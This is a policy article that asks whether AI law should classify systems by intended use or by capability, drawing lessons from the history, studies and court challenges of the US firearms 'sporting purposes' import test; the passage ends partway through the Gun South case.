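# Should AI Law Classify Systems by Intended Use or by Capability? Lessons from the Sporting-Purposes Test for Imported Guns

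## What is the difference between regulating a product by its purpose and by its capability?

Most product laws cover only some products, so legislators need a way to define which ones. The two basic options are to sort products by purpose, meaning what a product is for, or by capability, meaning what it can do. The choice hardly matters for many goods, because the only job they can do is also their purpose. It matters a great deal for goods with many uses, such as guns and artificial intelligence.

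AI legislators have tried both methods. The European Union's AI Act bases many of its duties on a system's intended use, while California's law on the most powerful models relies on the amount of computing used to train them. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, trace the two American approaches to two texts. A 2018 defence act defined AI by what a system can do, such as learning from data or solving tasks that call for human-like perception. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill, covered software according to the decisions it affects. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, drafters had to revise the capability-based definitions to make sure they covered it, while the wording of the 2019 bill needed no update. A rule about hiring software still applies when the underlying technology changes, but someone has to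 establish what the software is for.

The United States has dealt with that problem in gun imports for half a century. Since 1968, federal law has barred the import of most firearms unless they suit "sporting purposes". The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) applies the rule and has spent decades working out what the phrase means, while importers sued and manufacturers redesigned their guns.

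### Four classification triggers

A rule's classification trigger is the fact about a product that decides whether the rule applies to it. Purpose and capability are the two ends of a scale of triggers, with at least two useful ones in between. A rifle and a chatbot show how the result changes along the scale. The rifle is the SAR8 Sporter, a modified version of a German assault rifle, which Springfield imported between 1989 and 1997. Its history comes from *Springfield, Inc. v. Buckles*, a 2002 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The chatbot is an imaginary general assistant that runs on a very large language model and that its developer sells as a writing aid.

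**Declared purpose** is what the maker or seller says the product is for. If the law used declared purpose, the SAR8 would be allowed into the country, because Springfield called it a "Sporter" and insisted that sport was its only use. The chatbot would count as a writing aid, and rules that apply only to hiring tools would not cover it even if employers used it to rank job applicants. The AI Act's "intended purpose" is close to declared purpose, since it covers the use a provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the Act mostly relies on providers to classify their own systems, with outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

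**Objective intent** is a purpose that officials infer from evidence, whatever the maker declares. In American medical-device law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) allows officials to infer a firm's intent from its statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. They may also infer it from the firm's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose not on the label, but a device maker's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device this way is not enough by itself. For the SAR8, officials would consider the rifle's military ancestry and actual users, regardless of its name. ATF's director pointed out that criminals often used rifles of this kind. Police asked for traces of seven such rifles in 1991 and 1,024 in 1997. The chatbot would count as a hiring tool if its developer sought recruiters as customers or knowingly supplied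 it to them for hiring.

A **feature test** classifies a product by a list of design features instead of by anyone's intent. In 1989, ATF adopted a test that disqualified any rifle with one of seven military features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. The SAR8 passed because manufacturers had removed all seven. A list for chatbots might include the ability to run code or to send messages without a person's approval. A chatbot that only returned text would not be covered until an update gave it one of those functions.

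**Latent capability**, at the far end, is what a product can do, whether or not anyone advertises it or uses it that way. In April 1998 the Treasury Department, ATF's parent at the time, announced that modified assault rifles failed the import test if they could accept large military magazines, those holding more than ten rounds. The SAR8 lost its permits. Springfield objected, correctly, that a rifle that takes a large magazine also takes a small one, but the director held that the ability to accept the large one was decisive. For the chatbot, officials would ask what skilled testers could get the underlying model to do, such as help someone break into a computer network. Or they could use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the ability itself. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. As Maldonado explains in *AI's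 Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so that figure would determine whether the chatbot's model is covered, regardless of the purpose for which it is sold.

The line between feature tests and capability tests is not sharp, since a magazine well is a design feature too. The tests differ in how officials use such facts. A bayonet mount matters mainly as a clue that somebody designed the gun for soldiers, whereas a thirty-round magazine changes how many shots a person can fire before reloading. Sellers also have less control over the evidence as the test moves from purpose to features to capability. A firm can rewrite its marketing in an afternoon and can often redesign a part in a few months, but it can rarely remove a central ability without making the product worse. Capability rules take officials more effort to apply,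 because running a test is harder than reading a label. A compute threshold is an attempt to combine the strength of a capability rule with the ease of reading a label, and it works only as long as the amount of compute tracks the system's ability.

### Where the sporting-purposes test sits

The *Unlawful acts* section of the U.S. Code, 18 U.S.C. 922(l), prohibits knowingly importing a firearm or ammunition except as section 925(d) provides. Section 925(d) of the U.S. Code (2012) lists four exceptions. Three are narrow: guns for research or for certain military competition and training, unserviceable museum pieces, and guns that return with the person who took them abroad. Commercial imports depend on the remaining one, section 925(d)(3). To qualify, a gun must be of a type "generally recognized as particularly suitable for or readily adaptable ...", and it must be neither military surplus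 nor a weapon, such as a machine gun, covered by the National Firearms Act. ATF's *Report on the Importability of Certain Shotguns* (2012) describes this sporting-purposes test as the only legal route for importing guns in any quantity for private owners.

The government, not the importer, decides whether a gun meets the sporting-purposes test. The statutory standard is whether the gun is generally recognised as suited to sporting purposes, and Congress gave that judgment to the Treasury Secretary in 1968 and later to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to ATF. Importers can argue their case, but what they submit is only evidence. ATF's application form already requires an explanation of why a handgun barrel suits sporting purposes, and a proposal that ATF published in the Federal Register (2026) would extend that requirement to rifle parts. ATF's *Report and Recommendation on the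 Importability of Certain Semiautomatic Rifles* (1989) describes how the importer of the Striker-12, a South African riot-control shotgun, submitted information that the gun suited police-style shooting competitions. ATF decided that such competitions were not a sporting purpose and refused the import. The statute also requires the government to let a gun in conditionally so that officials can examine and test it before they rule.

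So the test is about purpose, but ATF applies it largely by examining the physical gun, which places it between objective intent and a feature test. The phrase "readily adaptable" could have moved the test much closer to capability, because it might cover any gun that an owner could modify for hunting. ATF rejected that reading in 1989 because it would have let in virtually every rifle. The agency insisted on judging "the characteristics of the firearm that exist at the time of importation", and the appeals court found its reasoning persuasive in the Springfield case. The characteristics that count have changed several times since 1968.

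ATF's reason for rejecting that reading applies to other products too. Almost any rifle can hit a tin can, so officials learn almost nothing from the fact that a product can do something harmless. A capability rule sorts products usefully only when it covers harmful abilities, as AI rules based on compute are meant to do. Under the sporting-purposes test, officials instead consider whether the use people recognise for a gun is benign.

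### Three yardsticks

Whether a trigger is good depends on how well it works for the officials who apply it and the firms that must comply with it.

**Administrability** is how cheaply, quickly and predictably officials and firms can apply a rule. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count the feasibility of enforcement among the main factors in designing any AI law. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, add that non-specialists must be able to understand and apply a law's definitions. The gun test was hard to administer for a long time. Until January 2011 ATF had published no guidance on shotguns, so importers had to rely on private letters and past approvals. Purpose-based AI rules are similarly hard to apply when the purpose is broad. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) found that practitioners classifying AI systems under the EU's Act were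 more confident when a system's purpose and context were clear, and often struggled with systems that had a wide range of functions or were still in development. Even a narrow tool can be hard to classify. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff on the job counts as vocational training, one of the Act's sensitive areas.

**Evasion** means escaping a rule by changing labels, design or supply route while keeping what the rule was meant to reach. A manufacturer that removes a rifle's bayonet mount to satisfy a feature list is complying if the rule was meant to reach bayonets, but evading it if the concern was rapid fire from a large magazine. Regulators therefore can't tell compliance from evasion without first deciding what the rule is for, and their arguments about loopholes are often arguments about its purpose. A similar problem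 arises in AI because developers can use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, to reproduce much of the larger model's behaviour with a fraction of the computing power. As Maldonado points out, two models with identical capabilities may then face different rules.

A **chilling effect** occurs when people give up lawful activity for fear of falling under a rule. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, which federal courts blocked because their broad scope could deter parody and satire, which the First Amendment protects. In the shotgun trade, any change to a design that ATF had already approved risked a refusal, which was a good reason to leave designs alone. A rule can also be too broad and forbid features that have legitimate uses. ATF's 2011 list of forbidden shotgun features included the forward pistol grip,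 and some of the roughly 21,000 people who commented wrote that disabled hunters and sport shooters relied on it. ATF removed the grip from the list in 2012, reasoning that it also helped with bird hunting and skeet.

These criteria conflict. A short, exact list is easy to apply, but firms can easily design around it. A broad standard is harder to evade, but honest firms will be unsure what it allows, and some will decide not to proceed.

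### Four limits of the comparison

Most of a gun's abilities can be judged by inspecting it. An official with a scale and a tape measure can apply much of ATF's 2012 shotgun list, which rules out, for example, a 12-gauge gun heavier than ten pounds or wider than three inches. Inspecting a language model's files does not show what it can do. Testers have to draw out its abilities with prompts, tools and further training, a process called elicitation, and a poor result may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) list the difficulty of reliable evaluation among the main differences between general-purpose AI and systems built for one task. Guns are therefore a more favourable case than AI for feature and capability rules. There is little reason to expect a rule that failed for guns to do better for AI, and even one that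 succeeded may not carry over.

ATF also judges a gun only once, as it is when it reaches the border, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks, and other firms can retrain it or connect it to new tools after its release. EU law covers such changes under the concept of "substantial modification", and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) explains that a change in a system's intended purpose can trigger one. Sun and colleagues found that the blurred line between a model and the system around it makes it hard to determine which firm owes which duties after a modification.

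The contrast is weaker for modern guns because they are modular. ATF's 2026 proposal would admit a frame, receiver or barrel if a sporting configuration for it exists at the time of import, and would let owners later build it into a non-sporting gun. Section 922(r) would still forbid using imported parts to assemble a semiautomatic rifle or a shotgun identical to one barred from import. In a comment that Senator Murphy's office (2026) published in August, three senators objected that the proposal turns the test into a "one-time paperwork" exercise at the border. The Congressional Research Service, in *ATF's Proposed Rules for Firearms Imports* (2026), notes that no federal body monitors whether people use the parts legally after delivery. An AI regulator that approves a base model but does not track what others build on it would face a similar problem.

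The gun law also favours a small group of uses, mainly hunting and organised target shooting, and ATF has refused to extend it to casual shooting at cans or to combat-style matches. That gives officials something definite to compare a gun with. A general-purpose AI model has no such use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* asks what the intended purpose of ChatGPT is and proposes making providers document several layers of function, from the technical operation through what users do with it to the social role it comes to play. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that such systems do not fit easily into one category. Wang and colleagues identify a problem for capability rules. Since people can repurpose a single model across many fields, rules aimed at the model itself may miss the places where the risk arises. Their point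 counts against relying on either purpose or capability alone.

The sporting-purposes test applies only to imports. ATF cited this limit when it defended the shotgun list in 2012, observing that American factories had made more than 743,000 shotguns in 2010 alone and that the import rule affected none of them. A buyer who wanted a feature barred on imports could get it on an American-made gun. AI laws generally apply to every developer who serves the market, wherever the developer is based, so users would have no exempt domestic substitute if a category were badly drawn. The gun record therefore probably understates how much an over-broad AI rule would burden lawful users. It may also overstate how easily firms could escape one, because a gunmaker can avoid the import test by moving production into the country, but an AI developer would gain nothing by doing the same.

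## What does the sporting-purposes test ask, and how has the answer changed since 1968?

Congress enacted the sporting-purposes test twice in 1968, in a crime bill that June and, slightly reworded, in the Gun Control Act that October. Its supporters were worried about imports of surplus foreign military rifles and of the cheap .22 revolvers that played a large part in crime. Senator Thomas Dodd, the sponsor, told the Senate that the whole aim of the import section was to stop weapons that criminals used and that had no sporting purpose. According to a 1998 ATF study of imported rifles, the Senate committee also wanted to leave good sporting guns alone. Its example was the rifles that Browning imported, some of them semiautomatic, meaning that they reload themselves and fire once for each pull of the trigger. So being semiautomatic did not disqualify a rifle in 1968, and ATF has never treated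 that alone as disqualifying.

The Senate debate raised the hardest case, the national matches at Camp Perry, Ohio, where many marksmen compete with military rifles. Senator Clifford Hansen asked Dodd whether those matches were a sporting purpose, and Dodd agreed that they were. Hansen then asked whether all the guns used there would count as sporting. Dodd said they would not, because a military rifle at a match was still "a military weapon used in a special sporting event". Under that answer, an importer can prove that people compete with a rifle and still lose. In 1998 ATF used Dodd's words against rifles popular in practical shooting, a sport in which competitors move through a course and fire quickly at several targets.

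Congress gave the Treasury Secretary "fairly broad discretion" instead of listing the features it disliked. The committee said a major reason was that it was hard to describe the bad guns without also catching good ones. Four senators objected that officials could then overrule the judgement that sportsmen expressed by what they bought. Their objection pointed to a weakness in the phrase "generally recognized", which doesn't specify whose recognition counts. ATF and its predecessor have since consulted a panel of advisers, hunting guides, magazine editors and the membership figures of shooting clubs.

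The first step was a one-day meeting on 10 December 1968 between the tax officials who then did ATF's job and a panel of advisers from the armed forces, the police and the gun industry. The advisers agreed that guns designed for hunting or any organised target competition qualified as sporting. They excluded "plinking", the casual shooting of bottles and cans, because any gun can be used for it.

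They also looked at a "sporter" version of the Beretta BM59, a rifle in the standard NATO calibre. They recommended admitting it and two similar rifles, a SIG and a CETME, as useful for hunting and target shooting, so long as the muzzle fitting was too narrow to launch a standard grenade. Twenty-one years later, ATF (1989) put the BM59 type on a list of rifles that nobody could import. The phrase in the statute was the same, but officials had changed their minds about which facts about a rifle count.

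### A points sheet for handguns

The tax officials hoped for a points formula that would work for every imported gun and asked each panel member to try to devise one. The effort produced a formula only for handguns. That formula is now the one-page ATF Form 4590. The passing scores in ATF's *Factoring Criteria for Weapons*, last revised in 2020, are the same as those ATF printed in December 1983.

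A pistol must first have a manual safety, be at least six inches long and four inches high, and have a combined length and height of at least ten inches. It then needs 75 points. The table applies the form's point values to a hypothetical pistol that has a manual safety and is 6½ inches long and 4½ inches high.

| Feature | Value on the form | Points scored |
|---|---|---|
| Length of 6½ inches | 1 for each ¼ inch over 6 inches | 2 |
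| Forged steel frame | 15 | 15 |
| Weight of 24 ounces with an empty magazine | 1 per ounce | 24 |
| .380 calibre | 3 | 3 |
| Firing-pin block | 10 | 10 |
| Magazine safety | 5 | 5 |
| External hammer | 2 | 2 |
| Double-action trigger | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **75 to pass** | **71** |

The pistol fails by four points. If the importer fits target grips, which are worth five, it passes with 76, although it fires the same cartridge from the same barrel. A more powerful cartridge would also have helped, since a 9mm pistol gets ten points for calibre and a .25 gets none. The sheet measures how far a pistol is from the "Saturday night special", the small, cheap handgun that worried Congress in 1968, rather than how dangerous it is. Weight, length and target sights are proxies for quality and sporting use.

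Revolvers are scored in their own column, with a lower pass mark of 45. A steel .38 Special with a three-inch barrel, weighing 26 ounces and carrying no target equipment, scores exactly 45. The revolver must also pass a drop test, in which a weight equal to its own falls three feet onto the hammer five times.

The form is very easy to administer, since two officials with a ruler and a scale should reach the same score within minutes. But a note at the top reserves ATF's right to refuse a handgun that reaches the passing score if it doesn't meet the statute. The form also applies only to complete guns, as ATF's *Policies & Procedures* explains, so it can't be used to judge a bare frame.

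### Rifles and shotguns, 1968 to 1986

Officials did not draw up a sheet for long guns because they saw no need for one. Apart from military surplus, which the statute handled separately, the rifles and shotguns that foreign makers sold to Americans before 1968 were mostly ordinary hunting and target guns. Officials assumed that any shotgun was sporting.

That assumption ended in 1984 with the Striker-12, a South African riot gun that holds twelve rounds and can fire them all within three seconds. Its importer pointed to police-style competitions. ATF's *Study on the Importability of Certain Shotguns* (2011) notes that the agency had earlier accepted such competitions as sporting, which helps explain the importer's argument, and that it reversed itself to refuse the gun. Officials then considered what hunters and clay-target shooters need, and decided that the Striker-12's size, weight and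 bulk made it too clumsy. They did admit a modified version of another shotgun, the SPAS-12, because its dimensions and altered configuration suited the traditional sports.

In 1986 the Gilbert Equipment Company applied to import the USAS-12, another shotgun with a large magazine. ATF examined and tested the gun, then refused it on much the same grounds, but also cited its magazine capacity. Gilbert sued and lost. ATF based both refusals on how the gun would perform in a recognised sport, which was closer to a test of capability than anything it had done with handguns, although the capability it assessed was benign.

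Congress amended the test that same year so that the Treasury Secretary "shall" admit a gun that passes, where the 1968 text had said "may". The Senate expected this to change little in most cases. Congress also barred the import of frames, receivers and barrels from guns that would fail the test, but ATF largely did not enforce the ban on barrels for nearly two decades.

### The 1989 rifle report

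In January 1989 a gunman with a semiautomatic copy of an AK-47 killed five children in a schoolyard in Stockton, California. That spring ATF suspended imports of rifles that had a military appearance, took large magazines and were semiautomatic versions of machine guns. Pending applications and existing permits covered more than 700,000 such rifles, over seven times the number imported the year before. A working group spent three months reviewing whether the rifles met the sporting-purposes test and reported in July.

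The statute refers to a "type" of firearm, so the group had to decide whether these rifles were one. It described what it called the semiautomatic assault rifle by three characteristics: a military configuration, a design derived from a machine gun, and a centrefire cartridge no longer than 2.25 inches. Because all three mattered, ATF admitted the M16/22 and the Galil/22, which copied military rifles but fired the small .22 rimfire cartridge. It also admitted the Valmet Hunter, which used the AK-47's mechanism in an otherwise traditional hunting rifle.

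"Military configuration" meant eight physical features. For each, the agency weighed a military use against any sporting one.

| Feature | Military use | Sporting use |
|---|---|---|
| Detachable magazine | Large ammunition supply, fast reloading | Common on sporting rifles, usually in small sizes |
| Folding or telescoping stock | Easy to carry, especially for airborne troops | Convenient on a hike |
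| Separate pistol grip | Control in automatic fire, one-handed shooting | Little, since hunters and target shooters rarely fire one-handed |
| Bayonet mount | Close combat, frightening the enemy | None |
| Flash suppressor | Hides the shooter, especially at night | Some kinds steady the rifle for a second shot |
| Bipod | Support when firing lying down | Long-range shooting, usually as an accessory |
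| Grenade launcher | Launching grenades | None |
| Night sights | Aiming in the dark | Very little, since night hunting is generally illegal |

Only two of the eight features had no sporting use. ATF judged the other six by their main purpose, even though an inspector makes that judgment by examining the gun.

The group meant officials to weigh a rifle's characteristics as a whole. After the report came out, ATF replaced this broad judgement with a checklist, under which any one of the features except the detachable magazine would disqualify a semiautomatic rifle. Importers could now predict whether any rifle would qualify, and they knew exactly which parts to remove.

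The group then defined sport as hunting and organised competitive target shooting, relying on the 1968 debates, the panel and ATF's own shotgun decisions. The broadest reading of "sporting" would cover any lawful activity with a gun, so every rifle would pass the test. The group excluded police and combat competitions because it thought Congress had used "sporting" in contrast to military and police work.

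The remaining evidence was about use. The group surveyed more than 1,800 hunting guides, and 706 replied. Ten reported that clients had used one or more of the suspended rifles. Of more than 50 technical reviews of the rifles, five recommended them for hunting. These figures are good evidence that guided hunters rarely carried such rifles, but weaker evidence that the rifles would not suit hunting. Most of the guides did not answer, and a later study for the Fish and Wildlife Service found that only 2 per cent of big-game hunters used licensed guides. The rifles were also fairly scarce, with roughly 100,000 imported in the year before the suspension.

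The statutory test is whether a gun is generally recognised as suited to sport, and a rifle that hardly anyone takes hunting is difficult to describe in that way. A new design therefore starts at a disadvantage, since it has no record of use. ATF made approval harder still by ruling on the type as a whole, so an importer could not get one model approved by showing that it was popular with hunters.

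ATF's director, Stephen Higgins, said the agency did the study because imports of the rifles had soared and police were reporting their use in violent crime. But the working group left criminal use out of its analysis and barred 43 types of rifle based only on their design and sporting record.

### The 1998 study and the large magazine

Manufacturers removed the seven disqualifying features and applied again, and ATF approved the redesigned rifles, as its checklist required. By November 1997 importers held permits for nearly 600,000 of them. Pending applications covered 10,000 rifles on 9 October and more than a million five weeks later. Thirty senators wrote to President Clinton asking for a suspension, and on 14 November he ordered a review lasting no more than 120 days.

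The reviewers counted at least 59 models, all descended from five military designs: the AK-47, the FN FAL, the HK91 and 93, the Uzi and the SIG SG550. All but one of the models could still take the large magazine made for the military original. The reviewers kept the 1989 list and added this ability as a disqualifying feature. The rule also covers rifles that need minor changes before a large magazine will fit, such as the ROMAK 4, an AK-47 variant for which changing either the rifle or the magazine would be enough.

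This is a latent capability, and ATF justified its decision by the rifles' ability to fire many rounds quickly. It also considered whether their military looks should count against them, and concluded that appearance alone did not affect their suitability for sport.

ATF had known about that capability in 1989 and had chosen not to make it decisive, so it had to explain the change. Its main reason was a 1994 law that banned many semiautomatic assault weapons and the manufacture of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The law did not amend the import test, but ATF took it as a sign that Congress no longer regarded rapid, sustained fire as sporting. For example, Congress had exempted rifles that could not take a detachable magazine of more than five rounds, whatever other military features they had. ATF also found no hunting or target sport that needed a large military magazine, and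 noted that twelve states limited magazine size for hunting, usually to five or six rounds.

The signal was less clear than ATF suggested. Congress had also exempted 661 named long guns as common hunting and recreational models, and four of them, including the Ruger Mini-14, were designed to take large military magazines. ATF answered that all four were American-made and that Congress may treat imports more strictly. ATF was right about the law, but with this answer it conceded that Congress could consider a rifle with this ability a sporting rifle.

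The 1994 law also made the new criterion effective. ATF had barred only rifles that accept magazines originally made for military weapons, so a manufacturer could in principle have designed a rifle around its own large magazine. But the law forbade anyone to produce such a magazine for the civilian market. ATF pointed out that the criterion would therefore keep out rapid-fire rifles in a way that it could not have in 1989. ATF kept the criterion after the law, including its ban on new large magazines, lapsed in 2004.

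The survey evidence was more mixed than in 1989. Of 198 hunting guides who answered, 26 had clients who had used these rifles in the previous two seasons, and 10 recommended them. Only 5 of 70 magazine articles contained relevant information, though one described how the rifles could be "excellent" for hunting in the right calibre. Of 31 target-shooting groups, 18 allowed the rifles in all their events. The organisation that governs practical shooting told ATF that shooters needed rifles of these designs to be competitive.

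ATF still found against the rifles because importers had to show that a rifle was especially suitable for sporting purposes, not just that people sometimes hunted or competed with it. ATF also doubted that practical shooting was a sport under the statute, and said nobody had shown it required a large military magazine.

### What the crime traces can show

Unlike its predecessor, the 1998 review took criminal use into account, on the grounds that the law's authors had wanted to keep guns from criminals. Its main evidence was police requests to trace guns. Police can ask ATF to trace a recovered gun from its manufacturer or importer to a buyer if someone used it in a crime or possessed it illegally, or if they suspect it is linked to crime. The table lists ATF's yearly trace counts for the redesigned rifles and the number of all rifles traced, with the share calculated from them.

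| Year | Redesigned rifles traced | All rifles traced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7 | 6,196 | 0.1% |
| 1992 | 39 | 6,659 | 0.6% |
| 1993 | 182 | 7,690 | 2.4% |
| 1994 | 596 | 9,201 | 6.5% |
| 1995 | 528 | 9,988 | 5.3% |
| 1996 | 800 | 17,475 | 4.6% |
| 1997 | 1,024 | 24,633 | 4.2% |

Between 1991 and 1994, traces of these rifles rose from 7 to 596 while traces of all firearms roughly doubled, so the overall growth in tracing explains little of this early rise. Much of it reflects imports, since the rifles barely existed in the country before 1991 and importers brought in about 425,000 over the next seven years. But the traces followed the imports closely, and ATF took the short gap between a rifle's arrival and its recovery by police as a sign of illegal trafficking. It had case files to support this, including one on an El Paso buyer who had acquired 326 rifles of one model in six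 months.

The later rise in traces of the redesigned rifles came mostly from an increase in tracing overall. ATF acknowledged in a footnote to its study that police began tracing guns of every kind far more often in 1996, and total requests rose from about 77,000 in 1995 to 194,000 in 1997. The redesigned rifles' share of rifle traces fell throughout that period. ATF nevertheless cited the growing number of traces as proof of a "sustained and continuing pattern of criminal association".

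Trace data have deeper limits. Police never recover many of the guns that criminals use, and at that time they did not trace all of those they did recover. ATF accepted that the numbers contained "unknown statistical biases". When it asked 26 city police departments directly, 17 had nothing to report, and 5 regarded the rifles as crime guns. Above all, a trace identifies the gun and its buyer, but not which magazine was in the rifle or whether anybody fired more than ten rounds. The traces support the claim that traffickers and criminals acquired these rifles, but they can't establish that the large magazine was the attraction. ATF was suitably cautious on that point, writing that the magazine "likely plays a role".

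### Shotguns again, 2011 and 2012

In its rifle studies, ATF had looked at the guns first and then asked about sport. In its 2011 shotgun study, it first asked which activities count as sports, because the answer determines which features are suitable. If practical shooting counts, a military-style shotgun may be well suited to it. The working group found that the main American practical-shooting association had about 19,000 members, close to the nearly 20,000 in the national skeet association. It left open whether practical shooting counts, because a change would also affect rifles and handguns, and settled on ten disqualifying features, including a magazine of more than five rounds.

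After the public comments, ATF made its final decision in July 2012 that practical shooting was not a sporting purpose. It argued that practical shooting came from military and police training, and that its 19,000 participants, equal to about 0.18 per cent of the country's 10.7 million hunters, were too few to determine what the community "generally" recognises. By the same measure, skeet, which ATF has always accepted, would come to about 0.19 per cent. Membership is a poor count of participants in either sport, but ATF used it only for practical shooting. Only the argument about military and police training supports the decision.

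The same report shows that once ATF dropped the forward pistol grip from the list, it also had to accept the side and lower rails to which owners often attach such grips, although those rails hold lights and lasers just as well. Eight features remained on the list.

### Parts that fit both kinds of gun

The test grew stricter for complete guns at almost every step after 1984, but it has recently loosened for parts. The 1986 amendment forbids importing "any frame, receiver, or barrel of such firearm which would be prohibited if assembled". A receiver, called a frame on a handgun, houses the firing mechanism, and federal law treats it as a firearm in its own right. According to *ATF Allows Importation of Dual Use Firearm Barrels*, a 2025 briefing from the law firm Wiley, ATF went on admitting virtually all barrels as spare parts for repairs.

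In July 2005 ATF announced that it would stop allowing these imports, even for repair or replacement. It explained in a follow-up letter that importers who already held permits had 60 days' grace. Many barrels fit both a sporting rifle and a military-style one, and ATF's *Open Letter to Federally Licensed Firearms Importers* (2005), dated 22 November, dealt with these "dual-use" barrels. Hausman reported in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review* that ATF would admit them if importers represented that they and later buyers would put the barrels only into guns that could pass the test. In practice ATF also refused barrels that had once been part of a non-importable gun, a condition the letter had not mentioned.

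ATF (2025) removed both conditions on 23 June 2025, when it issued Ruling 2025-1. A licensed dealer or importer may now import a barrel from any gun if, at the time of import, an "identified" sporting gun configuration uses it. Once the barrel is in the country, an owner may put it on a non-sporting gun, within the limits of other federal laws.

In May 2026 ATF proposed to write the ruling into its regulations and extend it to frames and receivers. Under its Federal Register notice, standard AR-15 and AK receivers could be imported because sporting rifles also use them, but the receiver of the Lahti, a 20mm anti-tank rifle, could not, because no sporting gun can be built on it. Wiley's later briefing, *ATF Moves to Ease Import Restrictions*, stresses that the proposal keeps the ban on complete non-sporting guns. Some receivers could therefore be imported even though the complete rifles they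 came from could not.

ATF defends the change partly on the statute's text. It used to read "of such firearm" as referring to the gun a part came from. It now emphasizes "if assembled" and asks whether someone could assemble the part into a gun that passes the test. ATF also argues that modern guns are modular and that dual-use parts make up far more of the market than in 2005.

The new reading is hard to reconcile with what ATF wrote in 1998. When a commenter urged it to admit guns that owners could readily adapt to sport, the agency replied that it would have no control over whether anyone adapted them after import. It would also have no control over what owners built from receivers imported under the 2026 proposal. In 1998 ATF kept out rifles that arrived with small magazines because they could take large ones. Under the proposal, officials would again judge a product by what it could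 become, but a harmless possibility would now count in its favour, so they would let in a receiver taken from a military-style rifle because someone could use it to build a sporting one. Since most receivers have some harmless use, the proposal would exclude very few of them.

The comment period closed on 6 August 2026. ATF's web page for the rule, *Importing Dual-Use Frames, Receivers, or Barrels*, still described it as a proposal in July, as did the Congressional Research Service in the week comments closed. No final rule had appeared by early December. Importers can already bring in barrels under the 2025 ruling, so they are waiting mainly for the extension to frames and receivers.

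## What have the courts said about the sporting-purposes test?

Importers have sued ATF over the sporting-purposes test since the 1980s, with little success. In *The "Sporting Purposes" Test for Imported Firearms*, the lawyers Ficaretta and Reeves found no successful challenge as of 2015 and expected courts to keep deferring to the agency. Four cases show why the importers lost, though some of the judges' reasons are weaker today.

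### Gilbert: police-style competition and an adjustable magazine

In 1986 ATF sent the Gilbert Equipment Company only a short letter refusing to let it import the USAS-12, a shotgun that Daewoo made in Korea. Gilbert applied again in February 1988, this time for 500 guns, and sent a videotape and a survey of state game commissions. ATF refused again and Gilbert sued. In *Gilbert Equipment Co., Inc. v. Higgins* (1989), Judge Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama adopted the recommendation of a magistrate, a junior judge who prepares cases for decision, and ruled for ATF.

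Gilbert argued that people used such guns in organised target competitions, which ATF classed as police-style combat games. ATF had treated those games as a sport in 1982, when it admitted the SPAS-12 shotgun on that basis, but had reversed that position by 1984. It told the court that it had misapplied the test in 1982. Importers of the SPAS-12 had still kept receiving permits, through what ATF called an administrative oversight. The day before oral argument in Gilbert's case, ATF wrote to them that it would now consider their applications one by one.

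Judge Pittman found no definition of a sport in the statute and therefore left the question to ATF. The judge reasoned that courts might otherwise disagree on whether target shooting is a sport.

The parties disputed whether the magazine should count in classifying the gun. ATF objected that the gun was about six inches wide with its 28-round drum and more than eleven inches deep with its 12-round box, while ordinary shotguns are no more than three inches wide or four inches deep. Gilbert answered that it had supplied a seven-round box, that the gun was only 1¾ inches wide with a box fitted, and that a maker can lengthen or shorten a box to hold any number of shells. On that view, capacity is a feature of the magazine and shouldn't count against the gun.

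The magistrate noted the answer in a footnote but never ruled on it. A court reviewing an agency's decision under the "arbitrary or capricious" standard looks only for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made, and does not settle disputed facts. The magistrate thought it "of no moment" that the same record might have supported the opposite conclusion.

ATF had a rational case. The USAS-12 weighed 12.4 pounds, compared with seven or eight for a typical sporting shotgun, which made it awkward to carry on a hunt and tiring to lift repeatedly at clay targets. But ATF had never before used weight or bulk to decide whether a shotgun was sporting. The magistrate accepted these factors as logical because they are "characteristic of all firearms", which is a poor reason, since a feature can be common to all firearms without having any bearing on sporting use.

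ATF also used Gilbert's advertising as evidence against it, because the company had listed combat uses for the gun and no recognisable sporting ones. ATF gave little weight to the sporting uses Gilbert claimed later. Officials who infer purpose from evidence can reasonably do this, because a seller has no motive to invent a use that would keep its product from being imported.

Gilbert also complained that the ruling deleted "readily adaptable" from the statute. The district court replied that ATF had admitted some Benelli shotguns because they were sporting guns adapted for police and soldiers, while the USAS-12 began as a military weapon and had never had the basic features of a sporting gun. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, affirmed in 1990 without writing an opinion.

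### Gun South: a permit and two assurances

Gun South, a wholesale dealer, learned that ATF had approved the Steyr AUG-SA, a semiautomatic version of an Austrian military rifle. It obtained permits for 1,700 of the rifles in October 1988. In January 1989 it ordered 800 and committed $700,000 towards the price. In February it obtained permits for another 3,000 rifles.

On 21 March 1989 the government suspended imports of five "assault-type" weapons, including the AUG-SA. Gun South asked whether the suspension covered AUG-SA rifles it had bought under its existing permits, and ATF said at least twice that it did not. The Customs Service then seized the shipment at Birmingham airport. The government offered to release the rifles if Gun South posted a bond and promised not to sell them, but Gun South sued instead. A district judge found that the government had produced no evidence against the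 rifle and ordered Customs to release the shipment.

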